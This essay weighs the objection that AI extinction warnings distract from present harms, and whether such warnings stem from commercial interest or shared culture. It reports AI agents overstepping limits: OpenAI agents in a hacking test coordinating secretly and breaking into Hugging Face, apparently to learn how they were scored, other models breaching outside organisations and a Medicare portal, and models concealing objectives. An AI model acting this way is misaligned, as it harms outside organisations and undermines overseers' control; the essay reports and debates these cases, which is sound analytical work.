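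In July 2023, Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years there would be a substantial risk of AI supplying the missing steps that stop most people from making biological weapons. That period has ended with no publicly known attack of this kind, but Amodei had predicted a capability, not an attack. In June 2026 his company, Anthropic, said that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The forecast seems to have been partly right, although this evidence comes from Anthropic's assessment of its own model.

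Reassurances about AI from 2023 can also be checked against later events. In an essay that June, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that AI had no goals of its own and was no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He may be right that AI won't come alive, but the events of 2026 made the comparison with a toaster much less convincing.

### When the agents broke out

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents had been taking a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised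 board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations, the first in April, during tests that staff had set up wrongly. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

People who fear a loss of control can point out that this closely follows Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. Like the system in his power-grid example, OpenAI's agents broke into other computers because it seemed useful for their task, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face or organise themselves, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its own systems were responsible.

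A security engineer might see a more familiar problem, since the companies had asked their models to hack and then failed to confine them. On this reading, the agents did what the test rewarded, but in the wrong place, and the remedy is better isolation, better monitoring and more careful staff. METR's account of the motive fits this reading, because curiosity about a scoring system is very different from a desire to take over the world. The harm was also far below Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold.

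The two readings are compatible, because a loss of control would probably begin with ordinary security failures, but they predict different things. If the trouble was mainly poor confinement, models should stay within their instructions once engineers have fixed the test environment. If it came from the models' own tendencies, it should appear in other settings and perhaps grow as models become more capable. In September the UK's AI Security Institute reported some evidence for the second explanation. In a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an older model. That is a worrying trend, but it comes from two models in one artificial test. It makes the fourth premise more plausible, but does not show that such systems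 could overpower everyone, which the fifth premise requires.

In May 2026 the sceptical columnist in The Spectator Australia argued that AI companies needed no further regulation to make them careful, because a rogue chatbot that escaped the laboratory would destroy their businesses. Less than two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company. Yet at the end of September Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

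## Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Philip Ball, a British science writer, thinks the uproar that followed the break-in at Hugging Face has people worrying about the wrong thing. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), he calls for urgent legislation against fraud, AI-generated child pornography, violation of artists' copyright, and deepfakes that undermine democracy. He accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger were sincere when they warned of extinction that September, but he thinks claims like theirs may obscure the real dangers, intentionally or not.

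Ball is making the distraction objection, which is that warnings of future catastrophe draw attention and resources away from harms AI does now. The objection is older than ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, reports that stories about superintelligence, "while important, may distract" from the pressing issues of the day. As that wording suggests, a warning can be true and still be a distraction.

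### The objection in four premises

In full, the objection runs as follows:

1. The public, newspapers, funders and legislatures have limited attention to give to the dangers of AI.
2. Warnings of extinction take a large share of it.
3. Present harms therefore get less attention than they would have had without the warnings.
4. Present harms deserve that attention more than the risk of extinction does.

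The argument concludes that people should talk less about extinction. Its first three premises are empirical. Attention is limited, but the amount that goes to AI can grow at the expense of football or tax policy. Suppose a newspaper runs 50 articles about AI in a month, 30 of them about present harms. After a dramatic warning it runs 90, of which 35 are about extinction and 35 about present harms. The share about present harms has dropped from 60 to 39 per cent, but readers get more articles about them than before. In this example, the second premise is true and the third is false.

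The fourth premise is a moral claim, but it also depends on how likely extinction is thought to be. Someone who thinks AI can't cause extinction will readily accept it, but their real objection is that the warnings are false, and the charge of distraction adds little to that. Someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent would need a further argument to accept the premise.

Some critics argue that a focus on extinction neglects people who are already suffering. Margaret Mitchell, who used to oversee ethical AI research at Google, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar argument about poorer countries, and quotes the complaint that wealthy parties are "minimizing future suffering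 while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". These are good reasons not to neglect present harms, but they don't settle which problem should come first, because extinction would kill the same people. That depends on how much good an extra hour or pound would do in each area. Work on present harms could do more good even if extinction is a serious risk, since we know far more about how to prevent fraud, for example, than how to prevent extinction.

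### How the critics put it

The pause letter of March 2023 cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Mitchell, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major. In a reply published by DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, the four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They blamed longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among our most important moral duties, and called it a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms. In a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), they wrote that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" and that accountability belongs with the people who build AI systems, not with the systems.

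Bender was blunter about the extinction statement two months later. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes her as saying that "AI bros" scream "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from data theft, energy use, bias and the pollution of the information ecosystem. Unlike Ball's argument, hers depends on the distraction being deliberate, a claim about motives that needs separate evidence.

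Nature made this objection in a June 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that disputes the editorial as risk assessment, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", whereas serious discussion of "actual risks" is. Using the word "actual" this way assumes the point in dispute. A risk is a chance of harm, so a 5 per cent chance of a disaster in 2040 is an actual risk today if the estimate is right.

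Ball and the Stochastic Parrots researchers also object that the warnings shift blame from companies to their models. Newspapers reported that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", but Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's point that engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. This is a fair criticism of the coverage. But even if the company is responsible for those lapses, it still matters whether the model is inclined to cause harm when it has the opportunity.

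### Korman's version

Zack Korman thinks that the distraction is happening inside the AI companies. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, starts from another breach. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government twelve weeks later, in an email to Medicare's public inbox. (The government says it has no evidence that the agent reached anyone's health records.)

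Korman argues, roughly, that people who fear extinction imagine a "machine god", an AI clever enough to get past any security control. Security is useless against such a machine by definition, so the only hope is alignment, which means making the AI not want to do harm. As evidence of this attitude, he quotes an OpenAI researcher known as Roon, who wrote that anyone hoping to contain these systems through human ingenuity is "going to have a bad time". Korman concludes that the doomers "are the risk", because they will put their effort into alignment and neglect ordinary security, and bad security is what lets agents into other people's computers.

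The argument is right that people who are sure every control will eventually fail may not bother to check the ones they have. But an AI could far exceed people at intellectual work and still be unable to defeat every control. Carlsmith's premises don't require an all-powerful machine either. A misaligned system only has to get past the controls actually in place, so the case for existential risk is a reason to improve them.

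Korman's causal claim also has little support. Roon's post is evidence of how one researcher thinks about the long run, but not of how OpenAI divides its budget. Haste and competition would explain a carelessly isolated test just as well. And some of the people most worried about misalignment work on containment. Redwood Research, for example, designs monitoring meant to work even when the model tries to evade it. A better test of Korman's claim would compare the security records of companies whose leaders fear extinction with those of companies whose leaders don't.

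### What five headlines do to a reader

The best evidence on the third premise, at least for individuals, comes from three experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each study, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, a second read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

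Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great the impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction objection holds for individual readers, the same headlines should also have lowered the ratings for immediate harms.

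| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
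| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance.

Six of the seven effects are in the opposite direction to what the objection predicts, though only the first is clearly different from zero. The exception, a drop of 0.42 in the second study, is the paper's best result for the critics, but it narrowly missed the significance threshold after adjustment. The third study found a small rise on the same question, and it deserves more weight because each participant rated all the statements about immediate harms, while participants in the second study each rated only one, chosen at random.

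In all three studies, people were also more worried about immediate harms than about existential catastrophe to begin with. They rated AI as both more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to do so.

The paper's title is a bit stronger than its results. Hoes and Gilardi write in the text that they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction, and Hoes says only, in the University of Zurich's press release, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further, citing the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

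The experiments can't show that warnings of extinction never distract from present harms. Participants could rate every danger highly, and they saw only five headlines, far fewer than in months of coverage. More importantly, institutions may have to choose between dangers even if readers don't, because an editor has one front page and a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

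### Editors, funders and legislators

The evidence on institutions is patchy. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British newspaper headlines in which alarmist coverage of AI often had existential themes. That gives some support to the second premise, but to test the third we would need to know whether articles about bias or fraud became rarer when articles about extinction became common. Attention to the warnings also seems hard to sustain. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who want more public pressure for AI regulation, write in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

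Funding figures give limited evidence about whether extinction warnings drew money away from work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. These groups kept their funders in the months when extinction was most in the news. But foundations plan grants well ahead, and a few examples don't show what total funding would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction.

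In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the most careful philosophical assessment of the objection. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.) The objection, as they reconstruct it, is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, gives technology executives more influence, leads companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

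Most of the supposed effects fail at least one of these tests. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for why investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, and it would also explain why people started worrying. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk, partly on the grounds that it ignored smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. If warnings of extinction were crowding out other concerns, we would expect him to have done the reverse.

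Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the objection is "largely unsupported", though they concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might put money into cleaning training data, which someone worried about superintelligence might consider a waste.

This seems right, but an unsupported claim can still be true. Their examples show that politicians kept working on present harms, which refutes the idea that extinction has taken over the agenda. They can't show whether politicians would have done more without the warnings. Extinction has also dominated at least one agenda. At the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international summits naturally concentrate on global problems, as climate summits concentrate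 on warming and leave air pollution to others. That is a reasonable defence of the agenda if others are dealing with the problems it leaves out.

### What AI researchers worry about most

Critics often add that experts are worried about things other than extinction. Nature's April 2026 article on doom warnings cited a University College London survey to support this point. For that survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed nearly 100,000 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses. Of those who responded, 3,718 wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

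The most common answers were about malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and jobs (7.1 per cent). Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4 per cent, behind hype at 5.1 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and in policy. Ball repeats a point about a smokescreen made by one of those colleagues, Jack Stilgoe.

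The survey is useful evidence that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they consider the risk real. Only 4.5 per cent named bias as their main worry, 4.0 per cent privacy and 0.9 per cent fraud, and the last figure doesn't mean that researchers think fraud is imaginary. Similarly, more homeowners would probably name damp than fire as their main worry about their house, but they still buy fire insurance.

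The 3 per cent figure is also low partly because the team counted alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0 per cent) and disempowerment (1.0 per cent) as separate categories. One answer could fall into up to three categories, so the total for all four is between 4 and about 10 per cent. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story".

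The survey has other limits. Only 7.6 per cent of the people invited responded, and about three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. They answered in the summer of 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

In the large survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, more than a third of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. This is compatible with the results of the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, because the same person can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still write "misinformation" when asked for one worry. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the Grace survey for treating researchers as forecasters, and for coming from an organisation with a focus on existential risk. The questions probably shaped the results of both surveys, since researchers looked worried about extinction when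 asked for probabilities but unconcerned when asked for a single worry.

A third survey, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), included both kinds of question. In late 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts to choose their top three concerns for the next five years from a list of 24. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent) and the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent), and misaligned AI wasn't in the top five. Yet the experts who rated misalignment gave it roughly a 17 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so the 17 per cent isn't an estimate of extinction. Still, the results confirm that people can consider a risk serious without naming it among their top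 concerns. Overreliance on AI showed the reverse pattern, ranking eighth among the top concerns but only twentieth for severity.

People can also worry most about something they think is unlikely. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that almost every AI leader its reporters ask in private names an engineered pathogen as the greatest worry, and adds that this "isn't a likely scenario".

About half of the respondents in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey thought AGI was inevitable. These people were more likely than those who rejected the idea to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent), but they were also more likely to name privacy (5 per cent against 2 per cent). They were much less likely to name hype. We can't tell why from a correlation, but believing AGI was inevitable evidently didn't stop people from caring about privacy.

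### Shared causes

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) argues that the "ethics" and "alignment" camps have more in common than their quarrels suggest. In the stereotypes it describes, people in the ethics camp care about bias, inequality and exploited workers, blame society and think AI is overhyped, while people in the alignment camp care about extinction, blame a technical problem and believe the hype. Real people don't fit these stereotypes well. Both groups want to tackle competitive pressure, weak accountability and the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A company that rushes out products without proper tests may release a biased hiring tool this year and a dangerous agent a few years later, and rules on testing and liability would help with both.

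Present harms might also contribute to existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways today's systems could make other existential threats worse without any superintelligence. For example, if AI-generated misinformation makes it harder for governments to cooperate during a pandemic, campaigning against it also helps address existential risk.

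Measures that address one kind of harm don't always address the other. The pause that the 2023 letter asked for would not have helped someone wrongly refused a loan by an older program, and an audit for racial bias probably wouldn't catch a model that behaves well only while its makers are checking. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* also acknowledges a real disagreement. It says the two sides differ mainly over how likely AI is to escape human control, and that their arguments about urgency and money follow from that.

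The distraction objection can't settle the main disagreement, because whether extinction deserves the attention depends on how likely it is. Whether warnings of extinction lead newspapers to neglect fraud, or harm its victims, has no bearing on whether Carlsmith's six premises are true. Many of the critics also doubt the first premise, but they need separate arguments for that.

Only Korman's version bears on the size of the risk, and it would make the risk larger. If AI companies neglect security because they are preoccupied with superintelligence, a misaligned system could escape and acquire power more easily. Anyone who accepts the third premise should then give higher probabilities to the fourth and fifth.

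## Explaining the warnings by interests and culture

When the head of an AI company says that AI might kill everyone, many people first ask what he stands to gain. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Hot Air, 2026) tells readers that however cynical they are, they "are not cynical enough", and interprets Amodei's warnings as a campaign for rules that his friends, relatives and investors would enforce. Other critics explain the warnings by culture, since many of the people who give them belong to movements that feared AI long before it could do much. Either explanation could be correct whether or not AI is dangerous.

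### What a motive can show

Both explanations are debunking arguments, which try to discredit a belief by tracing it to a cause unrelated to its truth. People who make them can easily commit the genetic fallacy of treating a claim's origin as proof that it is false. *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, a column in Talking Points Memo, avoids this. The columnist finds the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism absurd, and is troubled that so many people who fear AI belong to those movements. But he adds that "AI is fine" does not follow.

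A motive does matter when we have only someone's word. Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her brakes are worn out, and half of all cars like hers need new brakes. How far she should believe him depends on how often he says this to people whose brakes are fine:

odds after hearing it = odds before × (chance he says it if it is true ÷ chance he says it if it is false).

An honest mechanic recommends new brakes to 95 per cent of the drivers who need them and, by mistake, to 5 per cent of those who don't. If half of the drivers need new brakes, his recommendation raises the probability that a driver needs them from 50 to 95 per cent. A greedy mechanic recommends them to 95 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second, so his recommendation raises the probability only to 54 per cent.

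If a greedy mechanic tells every driver that her brakes are failing, his warning is not evidence that they are failing or that they are sound. If the probability was 50 per cent before the warning, it stays at 50 per cent. But if he takes off the wheel and measures the brake pads in front of her, his greed no longer matters.

A critic also has to show that a warning is exaggerated before explaining why somebody exaggerated it. The writer C. S. Lewis invented a character, Ezekiel Bulver, who always explained why people were wrong without first showing that they were.

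### Danger as advertising

One commercial explanation is that a frightening product sounds powerful. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay on the dangers of AI whose main image was a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that Quartz counted 12 times. Quartz thought the essay read like a positioning statement as well as a threat assessment. That reading is understandable, because many customers would like to rent millions of tireless systems that are cleverer than Nobel laureates.

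In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims but presents the promised wonder as a threat. His targets were mainly academics and journalists. Philip Ball criticizes the industry on similar grounds in his Prospect essay. He argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose genius makes their inventions dangerous, and that the companies now seem to believe it. In his view, boosters and doomers differ less than they appear to, because both proclaim AI's immense power. He therefore wants critics to challenge this framing instead of arguing about probabilities.

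Ball is right that nobody should simply accept a company's account of its own product. But a flattering claim can still be true, and outsiders can sometimes test it. Hugging Face, for example, had evidence independent of OpenAI's marketing that AI agents could break into its systems. The charge of hype also applies mainly to Carlsmith's first premise, about what AI will be able to do. The third and fourth premises, about misalignment and power-seeking, don't flatter anyone who sells such systems.

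The theory that AI warnings are advertising explains boasts about dangerous skills, such as hacking, much better than it explains a company's admission that it can't fully control its models. Car makers advertise speed, not brakes that may fail. If misbehaviour sold AI, companies would hurry to announce it, but the Japanese columnist yomoyomo (2026) notes that Google kept quiet about tests in which its Gemini model hacked other companies. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* cites a Wall Street Journal report that three companies were affected.

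Anthropic made such an admission in the document it used to sell its shares. It told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. Reuters saw a draft in September 2026, and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) confirms that this wording is in the version Anthropic made public on 26 October. Anthropic also said that its models had become better at concealing their objectives. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 in the filing by SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section is about 69,800 words long, more than four times as long as Meta's was.

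Some critics see the warning in Anthropic's prospectus as a sales pitch, but legal caution could also explain it. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* quotes John Coffee, an expert on securities law at Columbia, who says that disclosing a risk limits a company's liability for fraud if disaster strikes. Amodei had also publicly put his p(doom) at between 10 and 25 per cent, so his lawyers could hardly have left the subject out. The prospectus is therefore equally weak evidence that Anthropic is sincere or that it is advertising.

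Anthropic's spending is better evidence of its priorities than its prospectus is. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* reports that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. That seems little for a company whose head, Amodei, sees at least a one in ten chance of catastrophe. Savage Minds' *Anthropic’s IPO* adds that Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and can't cancel about 80 per cent of it, which gives it a strong reason not to slow down. In its favour, Amodei said in November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A delay costs money, but outsiders can't verify this one because only Anthropic knows its original schedule.

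### Rules that keep out competitors

A company can also profit from a warning that leads to rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. Regulatory capture happens when companies bend a regulator, or the rules it enforces, to their own advantage. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) gives the example of nineteenth-century American railways, which used federal regulation to guarantee their profits.

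In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", a remark collected with others of his in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In May 2025 he had called the possibility of uncontrollable superintelligence a legitimate worry, but said that Anthropic had hyped such worries far beyond the evidence, and asked why. By August 2026 he was comparing the federal testing Amodei wanted to a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. His suspicion about Anthropic's motive depends on his claim that the alarm was exaggerated, and the break-ins of 2026 have made that claim harder to defend.

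Amodei met the same suspicion on 12 September 2026, when he published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly because safety work is falling behind. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes his plan, under which outside evaluators would get the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and governments would later extend the arrangement to authoritarian countries. He did not ask for a moratorium. Sam Altman agreed about pacing, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

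By then Anthropic had filed confidential papers for its share sale. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found that some readers saw the essay as a marketing ploy before the sale, while others thought its plan was nowhere near strong enough. He quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which accused America of using "regulatory monopolies" to hold China back. yomoyomo found the rivals' instant agreement unnatural and suspected a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* shared that suspicion and argued that only rich, established companies could afford the rules.

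The word "cartel" is harsh but not absurd, because competition law often forbids rivals to agree on how fast they will improve their products, and Amodei wanted the American government to grant a legal waiver so that the companies could cooperate. But the share sale doesn't explain his proposal well, since he had already asked a Senate committee in 2023 for testing and auditing of AI models. The essay also led to speculation that the banks would have to cut the price of the shares or postpone the sale. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, though earlier reports had suggested nearly $2 trillion. Nobody can say how much of the difference, if any, was due to the warnings.

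The critics have a stronger case when they ask who would do the checking. The American Conservative claims that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. It also says that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator who depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient, which is a good argument for letting a public body choose and pay the evaluators, however likely catastrophe is.

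If the big companies wanted regulation to shut out small ones, they should have supported SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most start-ups would have been exempt. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked for weaker enforcement, then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and in 2025 it endorsed a milder successor. This record fits better with companies that warn in general terms and resist particular rules than with a joint industry plan to gain a monopoly through regulation.

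Anthropic's record is more compatible with regulatory capture than its rivals' records. Wilcox (2026) points out in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* that the company has lobbied for limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which would hold back Chinese competitors. But someone who sincerely feared a careless race would want those limits too. Most safety rules help some company, so it is more useful to judge whether a particular rule would reduce the danger without imposing unreasonable burdens, whoever proposed it.

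The critics have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist. PJ Media supports the cartel theory with a story from Marc Andreessen, who funds start-ups for a living. He says Biden administration officials told him not to fund AI start-ups because two or three big companies would dominate the field. Singal observes that Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, has more reason than almost anyone to oppose a panic. Huang would probably say AI was safe whether or not it was, so his reassurance is weak evidence, though he may still be right.

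### People who gain less by warning

Commercial motives can't explain where the idea of a threat from machines came from. Samuel Butler wrote about it in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and Wiener and Bostrom both published their warnings before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Ball mentions some of these precursors and argues that the industry has exploited an audience raised on such stories, which could explain why the warnings spread so easily.

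Many academics who give warnings have no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Academics do have other interests, such as grants, book sales and invitations. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) complains that alarm about AI has become a route to celebrity and political influence. That motive may explain some famous cases, but it can't explain much of the worry reported in Katja Grace's survey, since the thousands of researchers who responded didn't become famous for it.

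The commercial theory has the most trouble explaining employees who resign in order to speak. Robert O'Callahan, for example, left a Google team designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about existential risk, mostly through social pressure, and that worried employees keep feeling they have to leave before they can speak. He argues that companies using extinction as marketing would not discourage such talk.

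Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company. Those who refused stood to lose the shares they had already earned, which were often most of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write AI 2027, refused to sign.

Mowshowitz's argument counts against the simplest commercial theory, that any frightening talk about AI is good for business. It is weaker against the theory that companies want to control what is said about the dangers. A chief executive's general warning about AI can make his company look responsible, while an employee might describe a recent failure there.

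Other critics suspect that someone is organising the resignations. Wilcox notes that a communications firm sought interviews for Jacob Coxon, and Playtech reports that David Robinson, who left OpenAI in autumn 2026, hired a communications firm called Spitfire Strategies. Robinson says he alone decided to speak, and others accused of coordinating their departures have denied it. Someone who expects many calls from journalists might hire a publicist, and publicists can promote true stories as easily as false ones.

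Giving up a good job is evidence that someone means what they say, but it doesn't show that they are right. Sometimes it isn't clear what they mean. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril", but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that he didn't specify why he was leaving.

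### A shared culture

The cultural explanation fits people who sincerely believe their warnings better than the explanation by interests does. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the best-known version and set it out in a 2024 paper. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, followers of the first four hope that technology will transform or surpass humanity, while followers of the other three are concerned with reasoning well, doing the most good and protecting the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share members, ideas and funders, that their ideals descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and that they drive the race to build AGI. On this view, these movements produce both the promises of utopia and the warnings of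 extinction.

People outside the movements have noticed the overlap too. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* describes rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists as ubiquitous both among the people who build AI and among those who warn about it. In a New York Times column that Singal discusses, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued from this overlap that apocalyptic talk from leading figures at AI companies doesn't mean they have seen evidence the rest of us haven't, because rationalists have always talked about AI like that.

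Newport's argument is a good reason to discount what insiders say. If people who feared AI in 2015 went to work at AI companies because of that fear, their fear in 2026 is weak evidence about what they found there. They also aren't independent witnesses if they all learned the same argument from the same books.

But a shared culture explains less than Gebru and Torres need it to. It produced enthusiasts as well as people who want a ban, and Eliezer Yudkowsky started out among the optimists. The culture may therefore explain why these people care about AI, but not why some of them think it will kill us. The worry also extends beyond that culture. Most of the AI professionals in Severin Field's survey hadn't heard of instrumental convergence, one of the culture's central ideas, yet many researchers in Grace's much larger survey saw a real chance of extinction. A movement's ancestry in eugenics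 can be a good reason to distrust its plans for improving humanity, but it has no bearing on whether engineers can align an AI system.

Comparisons with religion have the same problem. Gebru has called the AI industry a collection of cults, with preachers who announce the end and followers who believe them. In Palladium, Landau-Taylor finds that predictions of technological apocalypse affect believers much as Christian millenarian movements did. An important difference, he notes, is that millenarians expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, not the destruction of society.

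A better test of the cult comparison is whether believers change their minds when the evidence changes. People who reinterpret every failed prophecy as a success are behaving like a cult, but Scott Alexander has lowered his estimate of the risk since 2023, so he does not fit that description.

Some critics remark on the warners' sex or private lives, which Singal calls "The Weirdo Argument" and rejects. He says that rationalist and effective altruist circles are heavily male, perhaps include more autistic people than the general population, and are known in some corners for polyamory and sex parties. He discloses that he gives to effective altruist causes and knows some of the people. Such generalisations are also unreliable. Ball writes of the super-smart men of Silicon Valley that "it's always men", but Daniela Amodei is president of Anthropic. Surveys of attitudes to risk usually find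 that men worry less than women about dangerous technologies, so being male would be an odd explanation for excessive fear.

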